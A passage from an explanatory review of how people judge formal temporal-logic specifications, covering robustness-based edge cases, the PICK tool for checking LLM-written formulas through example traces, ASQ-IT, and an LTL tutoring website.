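Both Lincoln Laboratory teams propose ways to help people judge specifications. Siu and colleagues suggest showing example runs next to the formula and rewriting formulas in equivalent forms that suit people better. They also suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, instead of whether a particular one is, to avoid the tendency to answer "valid". Hurley and colleagues suggest having software show a varied set of edge cases, which are paths that satisfy the specification with very low robustness.

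In the grid example, ordinary robustness can't reveal the danger on path B, because that danger comes from something the specification leaves out. Distances in the grid are whole numbers, so every path that satisfies the specification, including paths A and B, has a robustness of exactly +1. Time robustness might do better, because blue enters the danger zone one second after the rule expires. Low robustness is more useful when the specification's threshold is too loose. If a rule requires a gap of 5 metres where 50 would be safe, the low robustness of a path with a 5.1-metre gap reveals the problem immediately.

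No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested automatically chosen edge cases on people judging STL specifications. The nearest positive result concerns other formal languages. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called PICK for checking formulas that a language model has written:

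1. The user describes a requirement in English, and PICK obtains several candidate formulas.
2. It constructs two concrete examples on which the candidates disagree. For LTL, these are traces.
3. The user accepts or rejects each example, or marks it as unsure.
4. A candidate drops out after two answers that contradict it. The process repeats until one candidate with at least one vote in its favour remains, or none does.

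The user never has to read a formula. Each question involves judging a single trace, the task people did best in the LTL studies. Requiring two contradictions also protects against slips, a safeguard that Roy and Huang's method lacks. If no candidate is left, the user learns that either all the candidates were wrong or the user's answers were inconsistent.

In user studies, PICK significantly improved accuracy for text-matching patterns and access-control rules. For LTL, novices who used it did as well as participants trained in it. According to the talk *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), these novices had essentially no knowledge of LTL and only classified traces. The candidates were people's answers from the earlier studies of misconceptions, so the wrong ones were realistic. The median number of classifications was 8 with three candidates, 10 with seven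 and 13 with nine.

This is good evidence for working with examples, but it doesn't show that formulas are readable, because people using the method don't have to read them. It also tests only whether people can pick the formula that matches a sentence, not whether that formula would keep a machine safe. If every candidate formula has the same flaw, no example will reveal it. Prasad and colleagues also note that the examples must be small and easy to assess. A light that is on or off at each step meets that condition more easily than 60 seconds of gap readings, and a person may not know whether a recovery in 2.1 seconds is acceptable when one in 2 seconds is.

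A tool called ASQ-IT had encouraging results on another task. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people without training in logic used it to describe behaviour they wanted to see from a trained agent. ASQ-IT turned their choices into an LTLf query and showed matching videos. Participants could generally form relevant queries and understand the results, and they improved with practice. However, they could use the tool while answering the test questions, and some found the results predictable only when the query wasn't too complex. Searching for examples of a behaviour is also easier than ruling out every dangerous one, since a user who never thinks to ask for "waits, then walks past red" won't see path B.

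People could also be trained to read the formulas. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes the LTL Tutor, a free website that generates multiple-choice questions from known misreadings. It creates wrong answers by changing a correct formula the way a particular misconception would, for example by deleting an "always". A learner who picks a wrong answer sees a trace on which the two formulas differ, and learners who keep making mistakes get an explanation of their most likely misconception. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them incorrectly. A missing or imagined "always" was the most common problem.

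These figures show which errors learners make, but not whether the tutor reduces them. In the 2026 talk, Prasad and colleagues model how the chance of a correct answer changes with the number of questions answered, allowing for the learner and the difficulty of the formula. Without a comparison group, such an analysis can't separate the tutor's effect from that of the course a student is taking at the same time. The tutor also covers only LTL, and its questions involve choosing the right formula or judging single traces, so a learner could master both and still overlook path B.
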